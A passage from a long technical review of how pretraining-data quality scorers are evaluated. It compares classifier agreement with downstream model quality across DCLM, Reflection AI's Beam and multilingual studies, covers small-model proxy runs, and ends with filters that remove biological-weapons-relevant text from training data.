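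In the theory, the final model's extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, only if the best model for the selected data is also the best for all the data. Systematic scoring errors can break this condition by shifting which model is best for the selected data, and part of the extra error then remains however large the pool is. A developer can make up for random misses by filtering a larger crawl, but that doesn't correct a skew in the filter.

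### Does lost variety explain the DCLM result?

*DCLM* suggests that people select text with too little variety, which might explain why AskLLM agreed best with the annotators but led to a weaker model than several fastText scorers did. The *QuRating* results make this plausible, since taking the top documents instead of sampling lowered average accuracy by up to 2.1 points. AskLLM's deficit on CORE was more than 2.5 points. CORE uses a different scale, but the two effects don't differ greatly in size.

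The explanation also works only if AskLLM kept a less varied set of documents than the fastText scorers did, and there seems to be no published measurement of this. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, DCLM's own fastText scorer beat a method designed to maximise variety by 1.3 points on language tasks, which are closer than code to what CORE measures. This suggests that variety isn't the main factor. Lost variety may explain part of AskLLM's deficit, but the difference in what the scorers' labels reward is probably the larger cause.

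An experiment could test whether AskLLM's deficit comes from the mixture of topics and formats it keeps or from the documents it prefers within each group. Researchers would sort DCLM's pool into groups by topic and format, then record how many tokens AskLLM and the best fastText scorer each keep from every group. They would then build two more datasets. One would contain AskLLM's highest-ranked documents from each group in fastText's proportions, and the other would contain fastText's highest-ranked documents in AskLLM's proportions. If AskLLM's deficit disappeared with fastText's proportions, the mixture would explain it. If the deficit stayed the same, the cause would have to be which documents each scorer prefers within a group. That could still include a loss of variety too fine for the groups to capture, such as a uniform tone.

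This would take four kept sets and several training runs on each. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.5 CORE points, three runs per set would be enough to detect a change of 1.25 points (half of AskLLM's deficit) at two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 1 point, it would take eleven runs per set.

A simpler experiment would test the effect of systematic errors directly. Researchers could make two versions of one scorer's kept set, removing a fifth of the good documents at random from one and the same number from a single topic in the other, then replacing them with other documents the scorer had kept. Held-out accuracy would be the same for both versions, so any difference between the trained models beyond chance would come from how the errors were distributed.

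## When closer agreement did go with better models

DCLM found that agreement with human judges was a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. Reflection AI reported the opposite from a similar comparison for its Beam model. The company's own scorer agreed best with judgments of quality on three tests, and models trained with that scorer needed less compute to reach the same loss. This is the strongest evidence so far for choosing a scorer by agreement.

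### Four scorers and three tests

Reflection AI first tried two public scorers, DCLM's fastText scorer and the FineWeb-Edu scorer, on a small set of documents its developers had picked by hand. Both did badly, so the company built its own.

Reflection AI had a large language model label each document as keep or discard, following handwritten instructions. On the hand-picked documents, this judge reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. If half the documents were good, that would mean the judge labeled 91% of all the documents correctly. The kappa between two of DCLM's annotators is about 0.42. But Reflection AI picked documents whose quality was unambiguous, so the higher figure doesn't show that its judge is more reliable than people.

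The judge then labelled several hundred thousand documents drawn from a sample of 522 million. The developers kept the mixture close to the ordinary web, but added extra documents in rare formats and ones that an older scorer had rated middling or good. They trained two scorers on these labels, a fastText classifier and another small model that they call their in-house classifier.

The first test measures how well each scorer predicts the judge's labels on ordinary web pages that neither in-house scorer had trained on. The second uses the documents that the developers hand-picked to expose particular failures, such as mistakes on well-written pages about taboo subjects. The third measures each scorer's Spearman correlation with a ranking of about 100 documents, which a different judge model produced by comparing them in pairs.

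| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Own fastText | In-house classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked documents (ROC-AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 documents (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

### From loss to compute

Reflection AI knew that agreement might not predict model quality, so it made training runs its main test. Each scorer sorted the same English web text into quality tiers. For each scorer, Reflection AI then trained a series of models of increasing size, using the same fixed schedule to repeat the better tiers more often. Only the scorer's ranking differed between the series. Reflection AI also measured loss on code and on STEM text, where it expected no difference because only the English web text had changed.

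They converted each model's loss into a measure called compute efficiency. First they fitted a curve to the baseline models' loss at different amounts of training compute C:

$$L_{base}(C) = aC^b + c$$

The constant c is the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. If a model trained on different data reaches loss L with compute C, its compute efficiency is

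$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/b, is the compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. A value of 1.35 means the baseline would have needed 35% more.

The in-house classifier reached 1.35 on general web text, averaged over the model sizes, with DCLM's scorer as the baseline. Reflection AI treats changes of less than 5% as noise, and this gain is far larger.

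A gain in compute efficiency can correspond to a small change in loss. If b were −0.15, for example, an efficiency of 1.35 would multiply the part of the loss above c by 1.35^(−0.15), a drop of about 4%. That can still be worth a lot of money in a large run, but it is weak evidence of how differently the two models would answer questions.

### Does the order carry over?

Reflection AI writes that the scorers rank in the same order as the models trained with them, and concludes that the cheaper tests can replace training runs. This can't be true of all four scorers on all three tests, because DCLM's scorer beats FineWeb-Edu's on the hand-picked documents but loses to it on the other two tests. Whichever produces better models, at least one test ranks the two in the wrong order and could lead a developer to choose the worse of these two public scorers.

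All three tests rank the in-house classifier first, Reflection AI's fastText classifier second, and the two public scorers below them. If agreement had nothing to do with model quality, the trained models would still match that pattern by chance 8% of the time, in 2 of the 24 possible orders. With only four scorers, the order alone is not strong evidence, and the size of the gain is stronger evidence.

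The test on ordinary web pages is also partly circular. Its labels come from the same judge that labelled the training data for both of Reflection AI's scorers, so it measures how well they copied that judge. DCLM's scorer was trained to recognise instructions and Reddit answers, and FineWeb-Edu's to recognise school material. If the labels had come from the FineWeb-Edu judge, the FineWeb-Edu scorer would presumably have come first. The other two tests are more independent, but Reflection AI chose the documents for one and configured the judge for the other.

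A scorer can improve a model's benchmark results while showing almost no agreement with a capable judge's ranking of documents. DCLM's scorer has a correlation of 0.017 with such a ranking of about 100 documents, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. In DCLM's own runs with 6.9-billion-parameter models, the same kind of scorer raised CORE from 38.3 to 41.0.

The 1.35-fold gain combines the effects of two changes, because the in-house classifier differs from DCLM's scorer in both its labels and its kind of model. Reflection AI's fastText classifier helps to separate them. It is the same kind of model as DCLM's scorer, but it learned from the same labels as the in-house classifier and reproduces them less accurately (0.850 against 0.949). If this order carries over to the pretrained models, as Reflection AI says, the in-house classifier produced better models than the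 fastText version did. That comparison would be close to a controlled experiment that DCLM lacks, one that varies accuracy while keeping the labels the same.

In an earlier study, Mizrahi and colleagues also held their labels fixed while they raised a scorer's accuracy from 75.4% to 82.4%, but the average benchmark score did not improve. They kept only the top-ranked pages and measured benchmark accuracy, whereas Reflection AI used a graded schedule and measured loss. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and so could noise in the benchmarks.

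Finally, Reflection AI was testing its own product. Its developers wrote the judge's instructions, built the winning scorer, set the sampling schedule and chose the validation text. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a replication by a group with no stake in the scorer would be very useful.

### Good ranking with poor labels

Studies of scorers for several languages offer more comparisons, though few of them vary accuracy and then train models. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) compared judge models with human labels in 35 languages. Fifteen annotators rated 511 English documents for educational value from 0 to 5, with three ratings per document. The researchers then machine-translated the documents into the other languages, so the human labels describe the English originals. Nobody checked whether a French or Finnish reader would rate the translation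 the same way.

They chose judges by Spearman correlation instead of F1 because filtering depends more on ranking documents correctly than on giving each one the right grade. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, tended to grade one point too high, so it had one of the lowest F1 scores among the twelve models they tested, but it was among the best at ranking. Suppose people grade five documents 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge grades them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every grade is wrong, but the order is right. A developer who keeps the judge's top two documents gets the right ones, but keeping every document graded 3 or higher would give three documents instead of two.

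Ali and colleagues therefore set cutoffs by percentile. They trained small scorers on labels from Gemma, Mistral and Llama models and kept a document only if all three scorers placed it above the chosen percentile. They compared this filter with the hand-written rules used for FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset, by training two-billion-parameter models on 14 or 27 billion tokens in each of 13 languages. They measured the probability that each model gave to correct benchmark answers, which is smoother than accuracy for models this small. With a cutoff at the 70th percentile, this probability averaged 6.7% higher than with the rules, from 15.8% fewer tokens. At the 60th percentile, it was 4.3% higher, from 4.8% more tokens.

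This is good evidence that the combined filter beats the rules. But it compares one filter with a baseline, so it can't show whether a more accurate scorer gives a better model.

In a smaller experiment in Spanish, the researchers trained one model on the documents kept by the Gemma-based scorer and another on those kept by the Llama-based scorer, setting each cutoff at that scorer's 70th percentile. The two models did about equally well, even though the Gemma-based scorer had a much lower F1. The researchers conclude that ranking matters substantially more than classification accuracy.

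The experiment supports half of that conclusion. It shows that a low F1 can be harmless when it comes from a shift in the grades, because a percentile cutoff removes the shift. It does not show that good ranking matters, which would also have required testing a scorer that ranked documents badly. The three scorers' rankings had pairwise correlations above 0.87. If the scores were normally distributed, two scorers with that correlation would share about three-quarters of their top 30%, so it is not surprising that the resulting models were similar.

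Both single scorers also led to worse models than the combined filter. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of requiring three scorers to agree. But the combined filter was also stricter, because a document had to pass three cutoffs instead of one. Stricter filtering had already given better results in their main experiment, and they didn't compare the filters at an equal number of kept documents.

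### Scorers trained on other languages

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compares several scorers by training models on the pages they select. In its French experiments, each scorer was a small classifier that took document embeddings as input. The positive training examples were instructions, exam questions and similar structured text, and the negative examples were web pages. One scorer was trained on French text, one on four Nordic languages, and one on Romance languages other than French. For each scorer, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the French pages it ranked highest.

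| Scorer for French pages | Spearman correlation with the French scorer | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| French | 1 | 40.9% |
| Nordic languages | 0.88 | 41.5% |
| Romance languages without French | 0.71 | 40.6% |
| None | – | 39.5% |

The Nordic scorer agreed more closely with the French scorer than the Romance scorer did, and it also led to a better model. But choosing by agreement among all three would have picked the French scorer, whose model came second, because it agrees perfectly with itself. Agreement with the French scorer also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how often the French scorer was right. The Romance scorer learned from more positive examples than the other two, so language isn't the only thing that differed.

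The differences could also be due to chance. When the researchers changed only the random seed used to sample a scorer's training examples, the French model's average accuracy changed by 0.8 points, which is more than the Nordic scorer's 0.6-point lead over the French one. The Nordic scorer also has a slightly worse average rank across the benchmarks than the other two. The experiment shows that a scorer trained on unrelated languages can be about as useful as a native one, but not that either is better.

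The same study tried harder negative examples, replacing random web pages with pages that an earlier scorer had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Such pages tend to be fluent but not very informative. Average accuracy rose from 40.9% to 41.7% with the French scorer, and from 38.6% to 38.9% with a multilingual scorer applied to Spanish. Telling good pages from fluent but uninformative ones is harder than telling them from spam, so a scorer trained this way would probably have lower held-out accuracy on its own task. If so, this resembles the case Mizrahi and colleagues found, where a harder task gave a less accurate scorer and a better model. The gains are again about the size of the noise or smaller.

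Changing the cutoff had a larger effect than changing the scorer. With the multilingual scorer, keeping the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10% raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, from 40.6% to 42.1%. At the 10% cutoff, all the French scorers compared gave accuracies between 40.6% and 41.7%, a difference of at most 1.1 points.

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, asked whether English labels are enough to filter other languages. They fitted a logistic regression to the training data of DCLM's scorer, using embeddings that place sentences from different languages in one shared space. They applied the regression to French, German and Chinese pages and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters.

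Most of their experiments compared this one scorer with no filtering. On six common-sense and science tasks in French, keeping the top 10% raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 50.4% with RedPajama2, a lightly cleaned web dataset, and from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb2. Unfiltered FineWeb2 did better than filtered RedPajama2, so the choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the scorer.

They also trained models on text from different parts of the scorer's ranking. The models' accuracy rose steadily with the score of their training text, and the highest-scoring text gave results about 6% better than the lowest-scoring. This supports the modest claim that a scorer's ranking can be informative about usefulness across its whole range, even if small differences between two scorers' rankings don't predict which scorer is better.

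In one experiment, Seto and colleagues translated the English training data into French and trained a fastText scorer on it. The model trained on that scorer's selection did worse than the one trained on an embedding scorer's selection, even when they used a better translation system. This reversed the result of DCLM's comparison of filter types, where fastText had beaten an embedding classifier by three CORE points. The reason may be that translated French uses different words from French written by people, which would hurt a classifier that depends on word counts. The researchers compared the two scorers only by the models trained on their selections, so the reversal doesn't show which scorer was more accurate on held-out labels.

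### Why DCLM's result was different

The simplest explanation is the source of the labels. Suppose that a label has correlation ρ with how useful a document is for training, and a scorer has correlation α with the label. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to usefulness, its correlation with usefulness is

$$\alpha\rho$$

Among scorers trained on the same label, ρ is fixed, so the one that matches the label best should select the most useful text. This need not hold for scorers trained on different labels. A scorer with α = 0.9 on a label with ρ = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.45 with usefulness. A scorer with α = 0.7 matches its own label less well, but if that label has ρ = 0.7, its correlation with usefulness is 0.49. The second scorer could look much worse when tested against the first scorer's label and still produce the better model.

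None of the scorers in DCLM's comparison had been trained on the human labels, so agreement with those labels measured how closely people's opinions happened to match what each scorer had learned from other data. Reflection AI's two scorers had both been trained on the judge's labels, and agreement should be most informative for scorers trained this way. The two public scorers in its table had not been trained on those labels, and their order varied from test to test.

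DCLM's runs with different reference sets are direct evidence that labels matter this much. Changing only the positive examples moved CORE by 6.3 points. The labels in the two agreement studies also rewarded different things. DCLM's annotators were told to look for harmful content, so some may have marked down a well-written page on a taboo subject. Reflection AI put such pages in its tests to catch a scorer that misjudged them. It is still unproven that the labels account for AskLLM's result in particular, since nobody has trained a fastText scorer on AskLLM's verdicts and compared the two models.

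DCLM also covered a narrower range of agreement. The fastText scorers behind its best and worst models were both near 0.73, and AskLLM reached 0.82. Reflection AI's scorers ran from 0.595 to 0.949. A narrow range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the ratio of the narrow spread to the full one, the correlation in the narrow range is

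$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With r = 0.9 and a range one quarter as wide, r' is 0.46 and R² is 0.21. DCLM's R² below 0.3 on individual benchmarks would then be unsurprising. The two sets of ROC-AUCs come from different labels and documents, so the ratio of one quarter is only a guess. A narrow range can hide a relationship but doesn't reverse one, so it can't explain why AskLLM, which agreed with people best, led to a model more than 2.5 CORE points behind several others.

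The two studies also used the scores differently. DCLM used a single cutoff, the top 10% in its main filtering runs, and treated all the documents above it alike. Such a cutoff separates two randomly drawn documents 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the time, and otherwise their order makes no difference. Reflection AI's final design has twenty equal tiers and keeps nine. If every kept tier had its own repeat rate, two equal pieces of text drawn at random would get different treatment 1 − (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 68% of the time. Measures of the whole ranking, such as ROC-AUC, should therefore be more informative for a graded schedule than for a hard filter.

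This probably isn't the main reason for the different result. Reflection AI found that its final schedule was only about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling evenly from the same nine tiers. Without that 10%, the in-house classifier's advantage over DCLM's scorer would fall from 1.35 to about 1.23. This is a rough calculation because the scorer comparison did not use exactly the final schedule. Most of the gain seems to come from which text the classifier placed in the upper tiers, and a hard filter would benefit from that too.

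The last difference is that DCLM measured benchmark results, while Reflection AI measured loss on web text. Training data can improve one and worsen the other. FineWeb-Edu, for example, improved exam results but made a model worse at predicting Reddit posts. Li and colleagues had also chosen their reference set for its benchmark results, so a comparison by web loss puts DCLM's scorer at a disadvantage. How much of the 1.35-fold gain this explains is unknown. Reflection AI could find out with little compute by running DCLM's 22 benchmark tasks on the larger models it has already trained with each scorer.

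## Testing a scorer by training small models

Reflection AI and the DCLM researchers trained models to find out which scorers led to better ones. A developer can do the same with small models. They rank one pool with each scorer, keep the same share of top-ranked documents, train an identical small model on each set and compare the results. This directly measures downstream quality for a small model, but the developer wants to know which scorer will be best for a much larger one.

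### What to hold fixed

The comparison isolates the scorer only if the runs match in everything else, including the pool of text being filtered. With a larger pool, researchers can keep a smaller fraction of the text and still fill the training run. DCLM therefore fixes a pool for each model size. A 412-million-parameter model trains on 8.2 billion tokens from a pool of 469 billion, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trains on 138 billion from a pool of 7.85 trillion. Both pools are about 57 times as large as the run. Li and colleagues point out that with a pool of 16 trillion tokens, researchers could keep less than 0.1% of the text and still have enough to train the smallest model. A filter that strict would leave under 240 billion tokens of DCLM's full 240-trillion-token corpus, far too few for a large model.

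The small model should also repeat data as often as the final model does. In Beam's final run, the model saw 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text drawn from 5.5 trillion unique ones, or about 1.5 passes. A test run of 100 billion tokens with the same mixture needs only 35 billion tokens of English web text. If it drew them from the full 5.5 trillion, it would not have to repeat any pages, and the test would not penalize a scorer for keeping very little text. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the available data in proportion to the run. In this example, that would leave about 23 billion unique tokens, so the small model would also make about 1.5 passes.

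The training recipe is harder to hold fixed fairly, because the best settings depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained separate 125-million-parameter models on DCLM's dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, using two similar learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights). DCLM's dataset gave the better model at the lower rate, but the other version did at the slightly higher rate.

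They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,c$$

Here a measures how well the direction that reduces training loss agrees with the direction that reduces validation loss, and c measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the validation loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B looks better.

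They propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. To test this, they ranked 23 datasets with small models and again with a larger model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used reduced ones. This is promising, but the largest models they tested had one billion parameters, and only six of the 23 datasets varied a score-based filter. Their proof that the method preserves the order of datasets covers only a much simpler kind of model.

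Li and colleagues found more stable rankings. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), and the datasets ranked in the same order every time. But the best dataset led the second by at least 3 CORE points in every combination, so a reversal was unlikely. The settings did change the size of the differences. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, DCLM's fastText filter added 2.7 CORE points under one pair of settings and 4.4 under another. A fixed recipe is probably enough to detect a large difference between scorers, but the order of two similar scorers could easily change with the settings.

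### How well small runs predict larger ones

Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes. The table gives the cost of one run at each size and the correlation of the results with those at 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per run | Correlation with 6.9B results |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
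| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

The paper calls these rank correlations but reports Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A few very good or very bad methods can produce a high r even if the methods in between change order. The correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only ten methods. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.96 for the smallest model and from 0.82 to 0.99 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

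Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran a much larger test, training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination. Several of the datasets differ only in their quality filter or its cutoff, including versions filtered with DCLM's scorer and with FineWeb-Edu's. For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which one would give the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

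Comparing results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, against 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the compute of the large runs. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Most of those were probably between datasets of similar quality, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Because close pairs are harder to rank, the success rate for two good scorers with similar results is likely to be below 80%.

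How well small models predicted full-size results depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough for ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed far more compute, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely predictable from anything smaller than the full-size runs. Random variation is part of the problem. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs on the same data reached 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets.

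Magnusson and colleagues found small models more informative when they measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A model that raises this probability from 10% to 20% has improved, even if it still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. With such measures, they could identify the better dataset over 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using small runs that took 0.01% of the large runs' compute.

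Reflection AI is less optimistic about very small models. It tests each change on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and reports little signal below 500 million, though it gives no figures for this. The two findings are compatible because Magnusson and colleagues predicted results at 1 billion parameters for datasets that often differed a lot, while Reflection AI was planning a run with nearly 5,000 times as much compute and wanted to detect small improvements.

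Reflection AI's threshold for a meaningful change in compute efficiency is 5%. If the reducible part of the loss scales with compute to the power −0.15, as in the earlier example, a 5% gain lowers it by only 0.7%. Few benchmarks could detect that difference, which is a good reason to compare small models by loss. Reflection AI also requires the gain to hold up across model sizes, since a gain that shrinks as models get larger may be gone at full scale. Its classifier's 1.35-fold advantage over DCLM's scorer is an average over the series of models, so it doesn't show whether the advantage was growing or shrinking.

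### How a strict cutoff can lose its lead

The best share of documents to keep also seems to depend on the size of the run. Reflection AI trained models on different numbers of its twenty quality tiers, starting from the top. The smallest models did best with the top three and the largest with the top six. The final run was much larger than any of these, so the company kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text.

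Repetition may explain part of this. With a fixed number of training tokens, keeping fewer tiers means repeating each one more often. The final design made about 1.5 passes over nine tiers. If these tests had the same token budget, they would have made about 2.25 passes over six tiers or 4.5 over three. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research in which returns from repetition diminished after about four passes. Larger models may also memorise text in fewer passes and so gain less from repeating it.

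But the best share grew even without repetition in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Mizrahi and colleagues trained over 500 models and estimated that the best share rises from the top 3% at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training compute to the top 30% at 10²³. If the rise is steady on a logarithmic scale, it follows

$$\text{best share} \approx 3\% \times \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{1/3}$$

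where C is the training compute. For DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter runs this gives about 12%, and the top 10% did indeed beat the top 15% and 20% there. For Beam's final run it gives about 96%, roughly twice what Reflection AI kept. The largest models behind the estimate used 10²² operations, so the formula can't be trusted that far out.

Nait Saada and colleagues also varied the share of data kept, the model size and the length of training, and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect the other result differs because it relies on extrapolation. That criticism is fair for the 30% figure but doesn't apply to Reflection AI's shift from three tiers to six, which came from trained models. A wider cutoff is therefore probably right for larger runs, but nobody yet knows how much wider it should be.

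Mohri and colleagues' comparison of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions shows that tests on a very small model can be badly misleading. At 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions stayed ahead even in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the trend did not suggest that the unfiltered text would ever catch up. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have chosen a filter, and training that model for longer would not have corrected the mistake. These runs made many passes over a small sample, so they exaggerate how soon a filter stops helping in ordinary training.

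When the best share of documents to keep changes, the best scorer can change too. Suppose scorer A is very good at finding the best 3% of documents but ranks the rest poorly, while scorer B is slightly worse at finding the best 3% but ranks the rest better. The table gives the average usefulness of the text each scorer selects, on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Text selected | Scorer A | Scorer B |
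|---|---:|---:|
| Top 3% | 90 | 80 |
| Next 27% | 50 | 60 |
| Whole top 30% | 54 | 62 |

Scorer A would do better in a small run that trains on only the top 3% of documents, but scorer B is the better choice if the large run needs the top 30%. Using A with the 3% cutoff in the large run would not help, because there would be too little new text to train on.

It isn't clear how often the ranking of datasets changes as compute increases. The scorers that Mizrahi and colleagues built from benchmark questions beat DCLM's selection at every scale they tested, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, so a scorer's lead can last over a thousandfold increase in compute. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends for different datasets cross frequently, but had difficulty telling real crossings from noise. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating. Extrapolation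 can in principle predict a crossing that results from a single size can't, but none of the eight methods chose better datasets for the same compute than ranking the datasets by results at one model size.

### A sensible order of tests

By DCLM's figures, testing ten scorers once each would take 260 H100 hours with 412-million-parameter models, 2,400 with 1.4-billion-parameter models and 37,000 with 6.9-billion-parameter models. On 64 GPUs, the tests would take about four hours, a day and a half, and 24 days.

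Label checks take almost no compute compared with training small models, so they should come first, but only to discard broken scorers. A scorer that can barely reproduce the labels it was trained on, or whose top-scoring documents are mostly advertisements, isn't worth testing with a training run. The check should use the scorer's own training labels rather than another model's judgments. DCLM's scorer showed almost no agreement with Reflection AI's judge model, and a developer who discarded it for that reason would have lost a filter that improves benchmark results.

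The developer can then train a 412-million-parameter model on each remaining scorer's kept set at two cutoffs, which takes 520 H100 hours for ten scorers. A correlation of 0.84 is high enough to rule out the clearly worse scorers but not to identify the best one, so perhaps four should be tested with 1.4-billion-parameter models, using three random seeds each, for another 2,880 hours. The developer can then train one 2.8-billion-parameter model for each of the best two, with the share and repetition planned for the full run, which adds 1,480 hours. The total is 4,880 hours, about a third more than a single 6.9-billion-parameter run.

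Given Reflection AI's experience with the smallest models, a developer planning a run at Beam's scale might skip them and begin by testing all ten scorers on models with 1.4 billion parameters. It makes sense to measure both loss and benchmark results at every model size.

Reflection AI now treats its label checks as a substitute for some training runs, because both methods ranked its scorers in the same order. This is reasonable for choosing between new scorers trained on the same judge's labels. If the developer changes the judge's instructions or the reference set, the earlier agreement no longer applies, and the developer has to test the new scorer with its own training runs.

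## Scorers that remove dangerous knowledge

Developers use a safety scorer to find documents that a model should not learn from, such as those useful for making biological weapons, and remove any that score above the cutoff. The usual alternative is to train the pretrained model to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where people can recover it with clever prompts or further training.

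In DCLM's comparison, a scorer's agreement with human judges was a poor guide to model quality. Accuracy could be a better guide for safety scorers, because their labels are closer to the goal. A label for educational value is a guess about what will help a model, whereas a model can learn a dangerous technique from a page that explains it. Even so, Rathi and Radford point out that their scorer finds text that contains the unwanted knowledge, and that other text may improve the same capability without containing it.

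### Counting the missed documents

Suppose a pool has 500 million documents, and 500,000 of them (0.1%) should be removed. A scorer with 90% recall leaves 50,000 of those in the training data, and one with 99% recall leaves 5,000. Suppose also that the first scorer wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless documents and the second removes 1%.

| Scorer | Target documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Accuracy |
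|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags nothing | 500,000 | 0 | – | 99.90% |
| 90% recall | 50,000 | 499,500 | 47% | 99.89% |
| 99% recall | 5,000 | 4,995,000 | 9% | 99.00% |

Ranking the three scorers by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order. Harmless documents outnumber target documents by 999 to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many harmless documents a scorer removes. The last scorer removes only 1% of the harmless text, even though its precision is just 9%. Developers can usually replace that text from a large crawl, unless the losses are concentrated in a useful subject such as ordinary biology.

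Developers should therefore compare scorers by their recall at the chosen cutoff. Any scorer can reach 100% recall by removing everything, so for a fair comparison, the cutoffs should be set so that both scorers remove the same share of the pool. For quality filters, by contrast, recall mattered less than precision when text was plentiful.

Recall is hard to measure when the target is rare. A random sample of a million documents would contain only about 1,000 target documents. If the scorer caught 990 of them, its measured recall would be 99% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the number of missed documents in the whole pool could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 8,000. Labelling a million documents is expensive, so developers test on collections in which the target is common, such as scientific papers or text written by a language model. The result carries over to the web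 only if dangerous web pages resemble the test documents.

### A blunt filter and a more precise one

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless, but they are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

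The blunt filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the target subjects. It removes every document that contains at least two of the terms. The more precise filter uses a neural classifier to score the documents that the blocklist flagged, and returns those below a cutoff to the training data. In the final training phase, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two-step filter removed 5.0%.

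On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, a precision of 44% and an accuracy of 55%. A scorer that flagged nothing would have been 64% accurate, because about 36% of the test documents were in the target class. Yet the models trained with the blocklist lost most of the target knowledge.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored singly | General benchmarks |
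|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-step | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% in both WMDP-Bio columns. In the first, the model sees all four options together. In the second, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others, so the model can't rule out implausible options by comparing them.

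Averaged over the two formats, the filters removed 59% to 67% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. If the scores are independent, the filters differ by at most about 1.3 standard errors, so there is no good evidence that any of the four removed more knowledge than the others. In the final phase, the second step returned nearly half the flagged documents with no visible loss of safety, and those documents were presumably mostly false alarms.

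The two-step filter might also preserve more of the model's general ability, but the evidence is weak. Most of the spread in the last column comes from LAMBADA, and the paper reports the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47% in this comparison and 52% in another, a difference nearly as large as the gaps between the filters.

None of these filters was designed to have low recall. The classifier removed a flagged document if any part of it seemed even 1.05% likely to belong to the target class. The experiment therefore shows that precision made little difference to what the models learned, but it provides much less evidence about recall. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with the classifier's cutoff at 50%, which removed only 0.9% of documents in the main phase and 2.0% in the final one, but they don't report benchmark results for it. Anyone could run the WMDP-Bio questions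 on that model to find out whether a much looser filter would have been enough.

### How good was the blocklist on web pages?

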